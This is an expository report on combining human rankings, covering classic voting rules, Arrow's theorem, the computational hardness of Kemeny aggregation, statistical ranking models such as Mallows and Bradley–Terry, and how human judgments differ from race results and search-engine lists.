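# Combining rankings made by human judges: statistical methods and the special features of human orderings

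## Rankings and the rules that combine them

Rank aggregation is the task of combining several rankings of the same items into one. A hiring committee does this when it merges its members' rankings of the applicants, and a researcher does it after paying fifty strangers to sort the same set of photographs. The theory goes back to eighteenth-century France, where Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet disagreed about how a group should choose from its members' ballots. Both views still have defenders. The same methods are now used to compile university league tables, to merge results from several search engines, and to combine the comparisons of chatbot answers that companies use to train language models.

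Human judges misperceive things, forget, vary in skill, and quite often want different outcomes, and their rankings reflect this.

### What a judge supplies

A ranking puts items in order from first to last. Formally, it must place one item above the other in every pair of distinct items, never place an item above itself, and be transitive, meaning that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. In this report, a judge is anyone who ranks or compares items. Voting theorists call the set of rankings from a group of judges a "profile".

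A ranking records only order. A judge who finds A barely better than B and a judge who finds it much better both write A > B. This loses information, but it also avoids the need to convert different scales into common units. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, give the example of hotels, where prices run into the hundreds and guest ratings stop at ten. Combining a ranking by price with a ranking by rating avoids having to decide how many dollars a rating point is worth, as averaging the numbers would require.

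Many tasks require only a partial ranking, in which the judge leaves some pairs unordered, for instance by naming a top three out of ten or by ordering only the films they have seen. The smallest useful case is the pairwise comparison, a judgment on just two items. Comparisons are easy to make, but a full ranking of ten items settles 45 pairs at once, and answers collected one pair at a time can be inconsistent. For example, a judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no ranking can express.

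The usual measure of how far apart two rankings are is the Kendall tau distance, the number of pairs of items that they put in opposite orders. The distance between A > B > C and B > C > A is 2, because they disagree on A against B and A against C but agree on B against C. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items needed to turn one ranking into the other. Every pair counts equally, so a disagreement about the order of the top two items adds as much to the distance as one about the bottom two.

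### Four rules and nine judges

Suppose nine judges rank three items as follows.

| Judges | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 3 | B > C > A |
| 2 | C > B > A |

Plurality counts only first places. A has four, B has three and C has two, so the plurality ranking is A > B > C. But five of the nine judges put A last, so A would lose 5–4 to either B or C in a head-to-head vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes this as the most pervasive problem with plurality, which is still the most widely used voting method.

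The Borda count uses every position. An item earns one point from a judge for each item that the judge places below it, so with three items first place is worth 2, second place 1 and last place 0:

- A: (4 × 2) + (3 × 0) + (2 × 0) = 8
- B: (4 × 1) + (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 12
- C: (4 × 0) + (3 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 7

The Borda ranking is B > A > C, an order that none of the nine judges submitted.

The other two rules start from head-to-head counts. B beats A by 5 to 4, C beats A by 5 to 4, and B beats C by 7 to 2. Maximin scores each item by the smallest number of judges who prefer it in any of its contests. A scores 4, B scores 5 and C scores 2, so maximin gives B > A > C, the same order as Borda in this case.

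John Kemeny's 1959 rule picks the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the judges' rankings. For example, the candidate B > C > A has a total distance of 10. The four A > B > C judges each disagree with it on two pairs, which adds 8. The two C > B > A judges each disagree on one pair, which adds 2, and the three B > C > A judges agree with it completely. With three items, there are only six candidates to check.

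| Candidate ranking | Total distance |
|---|---|
| B > C > A | 8 + 0 + 2 = 10 |
| B > A > C | 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 |
| A > B > C | 0 + 6 + 6 = 12 |
| C > B > A | 12 + 3 + 0 = 15 |
| C > A > B | 8 + 6 + 2 = 16 |
| A > C > B | 4 + 9 + 4 = 17 |

So the Kemeny ranking is B > C > A. Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, sets out a quicker way to see this. Any ranking has at least 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 disagreements, the sum of the minorities on the three pairs. Each pair on which a ranking goes against the majority adds that majority's margin to the total. B > C > A follows the majority on all three pairs, so its total is 10. B > A > C goes against the one-vote majority for C over A, so its total is 11.

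The same ballots have now produced three different orders. The difference between Borda and Kemeny is the interesting one, because both use the whole ranking. Both put B first, but Borda puts A above C and Kemeny puts C above A. Five of the nine judges prefer C to A, but three of those five put C just one place above A, while all four who prefer A put it two places above C. Borda counts those extra places as extra support, whereas Kemeny counts only the number of judges on each side.

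Borda and Kemeny can also pick different winners. Condorcet built an example with 81 voters in which A beats B by 41 to 40 and beats C comfortably, yet Borda's totals are 109 for B and 101 for A. Condorcet's followers hold that A should win because A beats every other item head to head. The mathematician Donald Saari has argued for B. Thirty-three of the ballots fall into symmetrical groups, in which each item comes first, second and last equally often, and Saari holds that these groups should cancel out. Of the other 48 ballots, 28 rank B > A > C and 20 rank A > B > C, which favors B. Each argument is sound if one accepts its premise, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no rule can always elect the head-to-head winner and also let every symmetrical group cancel.

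### Two reasons to combine rankings

The right order for the nine judges depends on why they disagree. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of voting. In the first, some items really are better than others, and each ballot is a noisy estimate of which ones are. In the second, voters simply have different preferences, with no correct ranking to discover, and the vote is meant to find a good compromise.

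Noisy disagreement, or perceptual error, arises when judges misperceive or misremember a true order. In *Better Human Computation Through Principled Voting*, Mao, Procaccia and Chen (2013) asked online workers to sort four pictures by the number of dots in each, for example 200, 203, 206 and 209. The workers' rankings differed, but the experimenters knew the correct order. Preference disagreement arises when judges want different things, as when friends rank restaurants for a night out. No single order is correct there, so a judge who differs from the rest has made no mistake. Members of a hiring committee probably disagree for both reasons, because they misread applications and also want different kinds of colleague.

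The two aims call for different standards of success. If a true order exists, a rule is better the closer its output is to that order, and an experiment can measure the distance. If there is no true order, people judge the rule by its fairness, for instance by whether it treats all judges alike and ranks one item above another when every judge does. With only two items, the choice of aim hardly matters, because majority rule is best by either standard. With three or more, a rule can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

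If more than half of the judges submit the same ranking, Kemeny's rule returns that ranking, whatever the others submit. In the example, if one of the two C > B > A judges switches to A > B > C, five of the nine judges hold that order, and the Kemeny ranking changes from B > C > A to A > B > C. Letting a majority decide the whole ranking is defensible when nine people are counting dots, because five of them are unlikely to reach the same ranking independently by chance. It is harder to defend when nine people share a budget, because the other four have no say in the result.

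Lederer and colleagues illustrate this objection with a hotel website. If a user wants results sorted 60% by price, 30% by reviews and 10% by location, Kemeny's rule returns the price ranking alone. Their alternative, Squared Kemeny, squares each distance before adding, so large distances count for more. Kemeny also proposed this rule in 1959, but later writers almost entirely ignored it. On the original nine ballots, B > C > A has a total of (4 × 4) + (3 × 0) + (2 × 1) = 18, and B > A > C has a total of (4 × 1) + (3 × 1) + (2 × 4) = 15, the lowest of the six possible rankings. B > A > C still has the lowest total after the one judge switches sides. When the rule combines just two rankings, the influence of each is proportional to its weight. For example, if price and guest score disagree on ten pairs of hotels and price has 70% of the weight, the output matches the price ranking on seven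 pairs and the score ranking on three. With more rankings, the proportionality is only approximate.

Squared Kemeny is not the better rule in general. Giving a minority a proportional share of influence is appropriate when its members want something different, but makes less sense when they have miscounted. When the aim is to recover the truth, the choice of rule can also depend on whether one wants the whole order or only the top item. Young (1988) showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that Condorcet's method finds the most likely ranking, while Borda's sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best single item. This result depends on treating voting rules as maximum likelihood estimators under an assumed pattern of error.

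### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

In the nine-judge example the three majority verdicts fit together into an order, B > C > A. They don't have to. Condorcet noticed that three judges are enough to break the pattern:

| Judge | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A > B > C |
| 2 | B > C > A |
| 3 | C > A > B |

Suppose judge 1 ranks three items A, B, C, judge 2 ranks them B, C, A, and judge 3 ranks them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, each by 2 to 1. None of the four rules selects a single winner. Every item has one first place, three Borda points and a maximin score of 1, and under Kemeny the three submitted rankings tie at a total distance of 4.

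Majority preferences cannot form a cycle if more than two thirds of the judges agree on the order of every pair. If more than two thirds rank A above B and more than two thirds rank B above C, then more than a third do both and therefore rank A above C. That leaves fewer than two thirds who could rank C above A, too few to complete a cycle. The majorities in Condorcet's three-judge example do form a cycle, but each is exactly two thirds. Madarasi (2026) notes in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* that when every majority exceeds two thirds, the majority order is the only Kemeny ranking.

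How often cycles occur in practice is less clear. If seven judges ranked five items at random, a majority cycle would occur 21.5% of the time, according to calculations cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Real groups don't rank at random, and the most thorough review of actual elections found that cycles have typically not occurred. That evidence is indirect, though, because ballots seldom record voters' views on every pair of candidates.

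Kenneth Arrow generalized Condorcet's puzzle in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern form of his result, which is that any rule for combining rankings of three or more items must violate at least one of five conditions. The conditions are that the rule must accept every possible set of rankings, always return an order (ties allowed), put one item above another whenever all the judges do, let no single judge dictate the result, and decide the order of each pair only from how the judges order that pair.

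All four rules above violate the last condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the nine-judge example, if the two judges who ranked C > B > A move C to the bottom, their ballots become B > A > C. No judge has changed the order of A and B, but B now has five first places to A's four, so plurality ranks B ahead of A, where before it ranked A ahead of B.

How much this matters again depends on the aim. Arrow called the conditions value judgments, and they concern what a group owes its members. When the goal is to recover a true order, there is good reason to drop the independence condition. If many judges place C between A and B, that is evidence that A and B are some way apart, and a method that compares A and B without using C's position loses that evidence.

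### Computing a Kemeny ranking

Plurality, Borda and maximin need only counting, but Kemeny can require a search through the possible rankings, of which there are 6 for three items, 24 for four and over 3.6 million for ten. If the majority verdicts contain no cycle, the Kemeny ranking is the majority order and no search is needed. Otherwise, finding it means finding the set of verdicts with the smallest total margin that can be overturned to remove every cycle. This problem is NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of items.

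Finding a Kemeny ranking can be hard even with a small panel of judges. With two judges the problem is trivial, because either judge's ranking is a Kemeny ranking. Computer scientists have known since 2001 that four judges are enough to make it hard, but the case of three remained open until July 2026, when Peters settled it with a proof whose central construction came from OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. Madarasi reached the same result independently.

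A computer can find the Kemeny ranking quickly when the list of items is short. The dot task of Mao and colleagues had four pictures, so a computer can try all 24 orders, however many workers took part. For twenty items, a method that builds the order up from smaller subsets considers about a million subsets, which is still quick. Most experiments in which people rank things by hand use far fewer items, because few people will carefully put twenty things in order.

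## Probability models of how a ranking arises

Although a voting rule's fairness can be studied without knowing how the judges arrived at their rankings, its accuracy depends on the kinds of mistakes they make. Statisticians therefore begin with a model of the judge, a set of assumptions that gives a probability to every ranking the judge might submit. They then look for the true order, or the item values, that would have made the collected rankings most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation.

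Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, imagines 100 people choosing between options a and b, one of which is better, when each person is right 60% of the time. Suppose 55 choose a and 45 choose b. If a is better, 55 people were right, and if b is better, only 45 were. The observed vote is therefore (0.6/0.4)^10, or about 58, times as probable if a is better than if b is, so a is the better guess. This ratio depends only on the ten-vote margin, so it would be the same for a vote of 505 to 495.

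### The Mallows model

Condorcet extended this reasoning to longer lists, and statisticians now call the result the Mallows model. Its parameters are a reference ranking, which is the true order where one exists, and a number p between 0.5 and 1. The judge compares every pair of items and puts each pair in the reference order with probability p, independently of the other pairs. If the answers contain a cycle, the judge discards them all and starts again; otherwise, the judge submits the ranking they form.

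Suppose the reference ranking is A > B > C and the judge orders each pair correctly with probability p = 0.7, independently of the other pairs. The three pairwise comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles. The cycle with A over B, B over C and C over A has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147, and the opposite cycle has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063, so the judge starts again after 21% of attempts. The probability of getting all three pairs right is 0.7³ = 0.343, or 0.343/0.79 = 0.43 once cycles are excluded.

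The same procedure has a compact formula. If d is the Kendall tau distance between a ranking and the reference ranking, then

P(ranking) = φ^d / Z, where φ = (1 − p)/p

and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At p = 0.7, φ is 3/7, so each extra disagreement cuts a ranking's probability to 43% of what it was. The correct order of three items has probability 0.43, each of the two orders at distance 1 has 0.19, each of the two at distance 2 has 0.08, and the complete reversal has 0.03.

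Discarding the cycles makes distant items easier to order than neighbouring ones. On a first attempt the judge gets A and C right 70% of the time, as with any pair. But the commoner cycle has C above A and the rarer one has A above C, so throwing out both removes more wrong answers than right ones, and the accuracy on this pair rises to (0.700 − 0.063)/0.79 = 0.81. For the neighbours A and B it stays at 0.70. Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, give the general formula for two items c places apart in the reference ranking:

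P(correct order) = (1 + 2φ + 3φ² + … + cφ^(c−1)) / [(1 + φ + … + φ^(c−1)) × (1 + φ + … + φ^c)]

At p = 0.7 this gives 0.70 for neighbours, 0.81 for items two places apart and 0.88 for items three places apart. The formula depends only on p and the number of places between the items, so a Mallows judge is exactly as likely to swap the items in first and second place as those in ninth and tenth.

Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, call the model somewhat unrealistic and attribute its popularity partly to the convenience of controlling all the noise with one number. When several judges rank independently under the model, the probabilities of their rankings multiply, which gives φ raised to the total distance between the reference ranking and all the judges' rankings, divided by Z once for each judge. Since φ is less than 1, the reference ranking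 with the smallest total distance has the highest likelihood, whatever the value of p. The Kemeny voting rule chooses this ranking.

For the nine judges in the previous section, the Kemeny ranking B > C > A had a total distance of 10 and the Borda ranking B > A > C had 11. The Kemeny ranking is therefore 1/φ times as likely as the Borda ranking. The value of p that best fits the nine ballots is about 0.61, which makes this ratio only about 1.5. The ballots are therefore weak evidence about the order of A and C.

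The method also works when the majorities form a cycle. In an example Young takes from Condorcet, 33 of 60 voters prefer a to b and the other 27 prefer b to a, while 42 prefer b to c and 35 prefer c to a. The ranking b > c > a agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 of the 180 pairwise votes, and the next best, a > b > c, agrees with 100. With three items in a cycle, the most likely ranking always comes from dropping the narrowest majority, which here is the one for a over b.

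### The likeliest ranking and the likeliest winner

The item most likely to be best can differ from the top item of the most likely ranking. Finding it requires adding up, for each item, the likelihoods of all the rankings that put that item first. The difference matters for Condorcet's 81 ballots, where A beats both rivals head to head but B has the higher Borda score. The two rankings that start with A have total distances of 73 (A > B > C) and 130 (A > C > B), and the two that start with B have 74 (B > A > C) and 113 (B > C > A).

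If the judges are reasonably accurate, the second ranking in each pair has a negligible likelihood and A leads, because 73 is less than 74. If the judges are close to guessing, the second rankings also matter, and B has the advantage in those. The summed likelihood is higher for B when p is below about 0.515 and higher for A when p is above it. With twice as many ballots in the same proportions, this threshold falls to about 0.507.

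Young argued in 1988 that Borda's winner is the item most likely to be the best when p is close enough to 1/2. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah proved a general version in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012). Their motivation was EteRNA, an online game in which thousands of players propose designs for RNA molecules and vote on which few a laboratory should make. The biochemists need only one excellent design among those they make, so the aim is to choose the k designs most likely to include the best one. When the votes are noisy enough, these are the k designs with the highest Borda scores. If the aim is instead to name the top k in the right order, the best rule changes gradually from Borda at k = 1 to Kemeny when k covers the whole list.

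How close p must be to 1/2 for Borda to do better depends on the number of ballots. In the 81-ballot example, a judge has to be right on a pair less than 51.5% of the time, and few experimenters would collect answers that unreliable. With small groups, Borda's advantage extends further from 1/2. Mao and colleagues, in their 2013 paper, simulated 100,000 groups of ten Mallows judges ranking four items at each of several noise levels. Borda made the fewest mistakes until p passed about 0.6, after which Kemeny was slightly better. At high noise, Borda's whole ranking also had fewer wrong pairs on average than Kemeny's. This can happen even though Kemeny's ranking is the most likely one, because the most probable order need not have the fewest expected errors.

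At the other extreme, with p near 1, Young gave examples in which maximin finds the most likely winner. Elkind and Shah consider this part of the analysis flawed, because Young's calculation appears to allow cyclic votes that the Mallows model discards. Procaccia and colleagues showed that the most likely winner in this case is always the top item of a Kemeny ranking. With three items, maximin gives the same winner, but with four it may not. For example, if A, B and C beat one another in a cycle by wide margins and D loses narrowly to all three, maximin picks D because its worst defeat is the narrowest. No Kemeny ranking can start with D, because moving it to the bottom would reduce the number of disagreements with the votes.

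These disputes concern a minority of cases. Elkind and Shah simulated groups of five or seven judges ranking five or seven items. In more than 80% of the groups, the same item was the most likely winner at every possible value of p.

### Voting rules that no noise model supports

Conitzer and Sandholm started from familiar voting rules, rather than from Condorcet's noise model, and looked for a noise model that would make each rule's result the maximum likelihood estimate. They required that, given the correct outcome, the judges vote independently and with the same error probabilities. Without this requirement, one can invent a noise model to justify any rule.

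For every rule that gives points for positions, there is a model of judges' errors under which the rule picks the most likely winner, and one under which it produces the most likely full ranking. In the model for the winner, the probability that a judge puts the true best item in a given position is proportional to 2 raised to the points for that position. With three items, Borda's 2, 1 and 0 points give probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, while plurality's 1, 0 and 0 points give 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Plurality therefore suits judges who often recognize the best item but, when they miss it, are as likely to put it last as second.

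Other rules fail a simple test. If two separate groups of judges produce the same outcome, pooling their ballots must produce it too, because multiplying two likelihoods that peak at the same place gives another that peaks there. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the item with the fewest first places, can break this requirement:

| Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|
| 6 judges: B > A > C | 6 judges: C > A > B |
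| 4 judges: A > B > C | 4 judges: A > C > B |
| 3 judges: C > A > B | 3 judges: B > A > C |

In group 1, C is eliminated first, its three votes pass to A, and A beats B by 7 to 6. In group 2, A beats C in the same way. In the combined group, B and C have nine first places each and A has eight, so A is eliminated first. Conitzer and Sandholm found that this rule can still be a maximum likelihood estimate of the whole ranking, though not of the winner. Maximin and Copeland's rule cannot be a maximum likelihood estimate of either. Copeland's rule scores an item by its head-to-head wins minus its losses.

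### Thurstone's model

The Mallows model describes only the order of items, while a random utility model derives the order from a value for each item. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two weights or handwriting samples on several occasions does not always give the same answer. Thurstone inferred that the impression an item makes varies between occasions. In this model, the impression follows a normal distribution around a typical value, with a spread called the item's discriminal dispersion, which is large for an ambiguous item. The judge prefers whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time.

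If S₁ and S₂ are the typical values of two items, σ₁ and σ₂ their dispersions, and r the correlation between the two impressions, the law is

S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where x is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the proportion of judgments in favor of item 1: 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70%, and so on.

The model includes the correlation r because a judge's impressions of two items can move together. A judge in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both of two handwriting samples, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, as when one very fine sample makes the other look worse. If every pair had its own r, the equations would always have more unknowns than observations, so Thurstone assumed that r was the same for all pairs. Five items are then just enough, because they give ten observed proportions for nine unknowns.

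Thurstone then simplified the law in stages, setting r to zero and finally making all dispersions equal. With the shared dispersion as the unit of measurement, the law becomes S₁ − S₂ = 1.414x. If 70% of judgments favor A over B, x is 0.524 and the two items are 1.414 × 0.524 = 0.74 units apart. Thurstone considered equal dispersions suitable only for rough work and expected a version with unequal ones to be more useful. For most of the following century, however, the equal-dispersion version was much easier to fit.

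The Normal RUM keeps r at zero but gives each item its own mean μ and its own standard deviation σ. The probability that a judge ranks A above B is

P(A > B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, it comes to 0.76. Raising B's standard deviation to 3 lowers it to 0.62, although the means are where they were.

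The spread of an item's values can represent either errors in perception or differences in people's preferences. Thurstone's law originally described one person judging repeatedly. Extending it to a group in which each person judges once requires assuming that impressions across the group also follow a normal curve. Thurstone thought this assumption was safe for lifted weights but less certain for handwriting or English composition.

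### The Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry models

The Plackett–Luce model gives each item a positive number called its strength. The judge fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing from the items that remain, with probabilities proportional to their strengths. If A, B and C have strengths of 5, 3 and 2, the judge puts A first with probability 5/10, and then B ahead of C with probability 3/5:

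P(A > B > C) = 5/(5 + 3 + 2) × 3/(3 + 2) = 0.30

The probability of B > A > C is 3/10 × 5/7, or about 0.214. A longer ranking has one such fraction for each choice, and the likelihood for a group of independent judges is the product of all their fractions. If two judges submit one of these rankings each, the likelihood is 0.30 × 0.214, or about 0.064.

The same model can also be described as a relative of Thurstone's. Each item's total is the logarithm of its strength plus independent random noise from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long upper tail, and the items are ranked from highest total to lowest. If A, B and C have strengths 5, 3 and 2, the logarithms are 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. If the noise is 0.20, 1.10 and −0.30, the totals are 1.81, 2.20 and 0.39, and the ranking is B > A > C. Each ranking has the same probability as it does under sequential choice. Because of this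 equivalence, which the psychologist John Yellott established in 1977, researchers can't tell from rankings alone whether judges choose one item after another or compare noisy impressions all at once.

With only two items the model reduces to Bradley–Terry, in which A beats B with probability γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B), where γ is an item's strength. With strengths of 5 and 3, this is 5/8. The usual form replaces each strength by its logarithm, the score u:

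P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

The difference between the scores is then the log-odds of a win, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The likelihood of a set of comparisons is the product of these probabilities, one per comparison. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who called the parameters "playing strengths". Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952.

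To see how far the models differ, suppose that neighbouring items are evenly spaced and that judges order neighbours correctly 70% of the time. The models then give these probabilities of ordering more distant items correctly:

| Model | 1 place apart | 2 places apart | 3 places apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Thurstone, equal dispersions | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

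The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models give nearly the same probabilities, and telling them apart would take a great many judgments. The choice between them has mostly been a matter of convenience. Both can place two items close together and a third far below them. The Mallows model differs more from these two, and it also cannot represent such uneven gaps.

All the models in the table satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then the rate at which A beats C is at least the higher of those two rates. The Normal RUM can violate this property. For example, if A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 63% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time, because C's value varies so much.

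### Fitting the models to data

For Bradley–Terry, Zermelo's original method still works. Start with equal strengths, then repeatedly replace each item's strength by

(number of wins) / (sum over its comparisons of 1/(own strength + opponent's strength))

Suppose A beats B in 7 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 7 of 10, and A beats C in 8 of 10. The estimated strengths of A, B and C start at 1, 1 and 1, move to 1.50, 1.00 and 0.50, then to 1.67, 0.94 and 0.43, and eventually converge to the ratio 4.54 to 2.13 to 1. The model then predicts 6.8 wins for A over B and 8.2 over C. These differ slightly from the observed 7 and 8, but A's predicted total of 15 wins matches the data, as do the totals for B and C.

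David Hunter showed in 2004 that Zermelo's method is a minorization–maximization algorithm and extended it to the Plackett–Luce model. Each step replaces the likelihood with a simpler function that equals it at the current estimate and lies below it everywhere else. The maximum of the simpler function is easy to find, and moving there never lowers the likelihood.

When all pairs of items have been compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the items by total wins, because its fitted win totals match the observed ones. An item's Borda score is also a count of pairwise wins, so splitting complete rankings into pairs and fitting Bradley–Terry to them produces the Borda order. The likelihood in this procedure is only an approximation because the pairs from one ranking aren't independent, but Fang and colleagues describe the procedure as a common shortcut.

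Maximum likelihood can also fail to produce an answer. If an item wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so the item has no finite estimate. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a unique finite solution exists exactly when, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Researchers with few comparisons often add a penalty on extreme scores or a Bayesian prior, which is nearly equivalent.

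According to Fang and colleagues, recent work has concentrated on large and sparse data, in which most pairs of items are never compared. If the pairs are chosen at random, the number of comparisons needed to estimate every score reliably grows roughly as n log n for n items, far more slowly than the number of possible pairs. In 2023 Mark Newman published a rearrangement of Zermelo's formula that often converges much faster than the original. A 2026 analysis found that it may fail to converge if the program updates all the strengths at once instead of one after another. Spectral methods set up a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners, and estimate each item's strength from the share of time the walk spends there, without maximizing the likelihood directly. There is still no general theory for very uneven patterns of comparison, such as those in which a few items are compared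 constantly and most are compared rarely.

The Normal RUM is harder to fit because there is generally no simple formula for the probability of a complete ranking, which is the probability that the random values fall in that order. In *Random Utility Theory for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2012) avoided this problem by treating the judges' unseen values as missing data. Their method, Monte Carlo expectation–maximization, uses the current means and variances to draw random values that agree with each judge's ranking, re-estimates the means and variances from those draws, and repeats. The scale's origin and unit are arbitrary, so the researcher fixes one item's distribution in advance, typically at mean 0 and variance 1. Each round introduces sampling error, but in their experiments it was controllable and did not affect the estimates.

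### Assumptions the models share

Most of these models, in their standard forms, depend on the same five assumptions about judges.

- Judges are independent. Multiplying their probabilities is valid only if one judge's mistakes carry no information about another's, once the true order is given. Judges who have talked to each other, or who fall for the same misleading cue, violate this.
- Judges are equally skilled. A single p, or a single set of means and variances, describes all of them.
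- Items are equally noisy. Plackett–Luce and the equal-dispersion Thurstone model give every item the same spread. Mallows has no spreads, but it makes every pair of neighbours equally hard to order. Only the Normal RUM lets the noise vary from item to item.
- There is one underlying order. Judges scatter around a single reference ranking or a single set of typical values. Thurstone saw the risk and limited the extension to groups that are not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about parts of an item.
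- The other items have no effect. In a random utility model, the chance that a judge ranks A above B is the same in a list of two as in a list of twenty. Plackett–Luce goes further with Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. Mallows departs from this assumption by accident. At p = 0.7, adding an item that belongs between two neighbours raises the chance of ordering them correctly from 0.70 to 0.81, although the judge's view of those two has not changed.

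## Human judgments compared with match results and search lists

The probability models in the previous section describe a judge, but researchers also fit them to race results and search engine rankings. If human rankings behave like race results, methods tested on races should also work on human rankings; otherwise, researchers have to repeat the tests with people.

### Judges, races and search engines

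A human-generated ranking is an order, or a set of comparisons, that people produce by judging the items. Judging here includes perception, memory and taste. In a Japanese survey, for example, 5,000 people each ranked the same ten kinds of sushi.

Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023, collects judgments on two items at a time. A visitor types a question, and the site shows answers from two unnamed language models side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie, or for "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. The operators discard votes from conversations that revealed a model's identity before the vote, and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the rest. They call these contests battles, and the resulting table looks like a list of chess ratings. The votes are still human judgments, because an answer wins only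 if somebody prefers it. Votes vary with visitors' tastes, but also because visitors ask different questions and a model can answer the same question differently each time.

A match result is a physical outcome, recorded by a clock or a scoreboard, and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the competitors. One widely used data set, described in *Choosing to Rank* (2018), covers 35 races from the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car series. It includes 74 drivers in total and ranks those who finished each race.

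The Plackett–Luce model fits match results naturally, even though no judge is choosing among items. Suppose A, B and C score points at random moments, at average rates of 5, 3 and 2 per minute, and the first to score wins. A then wins with probability 5/10 and beats B with probability 5/8, just as if a judge were choosing among items with those strengths. If the winner is instead the first to reach five points, luck matters less and A beats B 78% of the time. With a high enough target, the model resembles Thurstone's. These models are called gamma models because the time taken to reach the target follows a gamma distribution. *Probability models on horse-race outcomes* (Ali, 1998) tested them against normal models on horse races.

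A search engine produces its list by applying a fixed algorithm to an index of pages. Meta-search merges the lists that several engines return for one query. For *Rank aggregation methods for the Web* (2001), Dwork, Kumar and colleagues sent 38 queries to seven engines and kept the top 100 results from each. On average, a query produced about 423 different pages, of which about 285 appeared in only one engine's list and fewer than two in all seven.

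| | Human rankings | Match results | Search lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Misperception, different tastes, or both | Form, tactics and luck on the day | Different algorithms and indexes |
| True order | Exists for counting dots, not for sushi | None to check against; researchers infer ability from results | None built in; researchers often use human relevance labels |
| Lists and items | Often many lists of few items (5,000 lists of 10) | As many lists as events (35 races, 74 drivers) | Few lists of many items (7 lists, 423 pages) |
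| Completeness | Complete in small surveys, very sparse in large catalogues | Only competitors who took part and finished | Only each engine's top results |
| Repetition | The judge may answer differently, or remember the first answer | A rematch is a new event | The same query on the same index gives the same list |
| Drift | Tastes and standards can shift | Abilities rise and fall | Lists change when engineers revise the algorithm or the pages change |

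The row on true orders omits some human involvement. Volkovs and Zemel (2014), in *New Learning Methods for Supervised and Unsupervised Preference Aggregation*, point out that people don't generate the rankings in meta-search, so theories of user behavior are less applicable there. But they scored the merged lists using labels from human annotators, who had marked each document as highly relevant, relevant or irrelevant.

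The amount of evidence a researcher can collect depends on what repetition produces. A researcher can get a thousand lists by asking a thousand new judges, but sending the same query to one search engine a thousand times gives only one list. Two football teams can play again, but injuries and transfers may have changed both by then. For this reason, *A stochastic rank ordered logit model for rating multi-competitor games and sports* treats each competitor's ability as a random walk over time, so the estimate can change between events. Judges' standards also drift, but for different reasons.

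### Missing items

Human judgments, match results and search lists rarely rank every item. Sibony, Clémençon and Jakubowicz (2016), in *A Multiresolution Analysis Framework for the Statistical Analysis of Incomplete Rankings*, give the examples of customers choosing among the products on display, races with different entrants, and users expressing preferences about a small part of a catalogue. They also distinguish two kinds of partial ranking. A top three places all the other items below it, but a ranking of only the films a judge has seen contains no information about the rest. A search list can be either kind, because a page missing from the top 100 may have ranked 101st or may never have been in the index.

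The amount of missing data varies at least as much among human rankings as between human and machine rankings. Volkovs and Zemel used two meta-search collections, with 21 and 25 lists per query, in which about 35% and 65% of the possible entries were missing for an average query. They also analyzed MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings by 943 people, in which more than 94% of the possible entries were missing, whereas the sushi survey has no missing data.

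Gaps like these affect which aggregation rule works best. Dwork and colleagues merged the seven engines' lists in several ways and measured how far each result was from the original lists. The Borda count did worst. On each of three distance measures, its result was more than twice as far away as that of the best method, a random walk. At each step of the walk, the program picks a page at random from all the pages the engines returned. It moves there if a majority of the engines that ranked both pages put the new one higher, and otherwise it stays where it is. As with the spectral methods in the previous section, pages where the walk spends more time rank higher.

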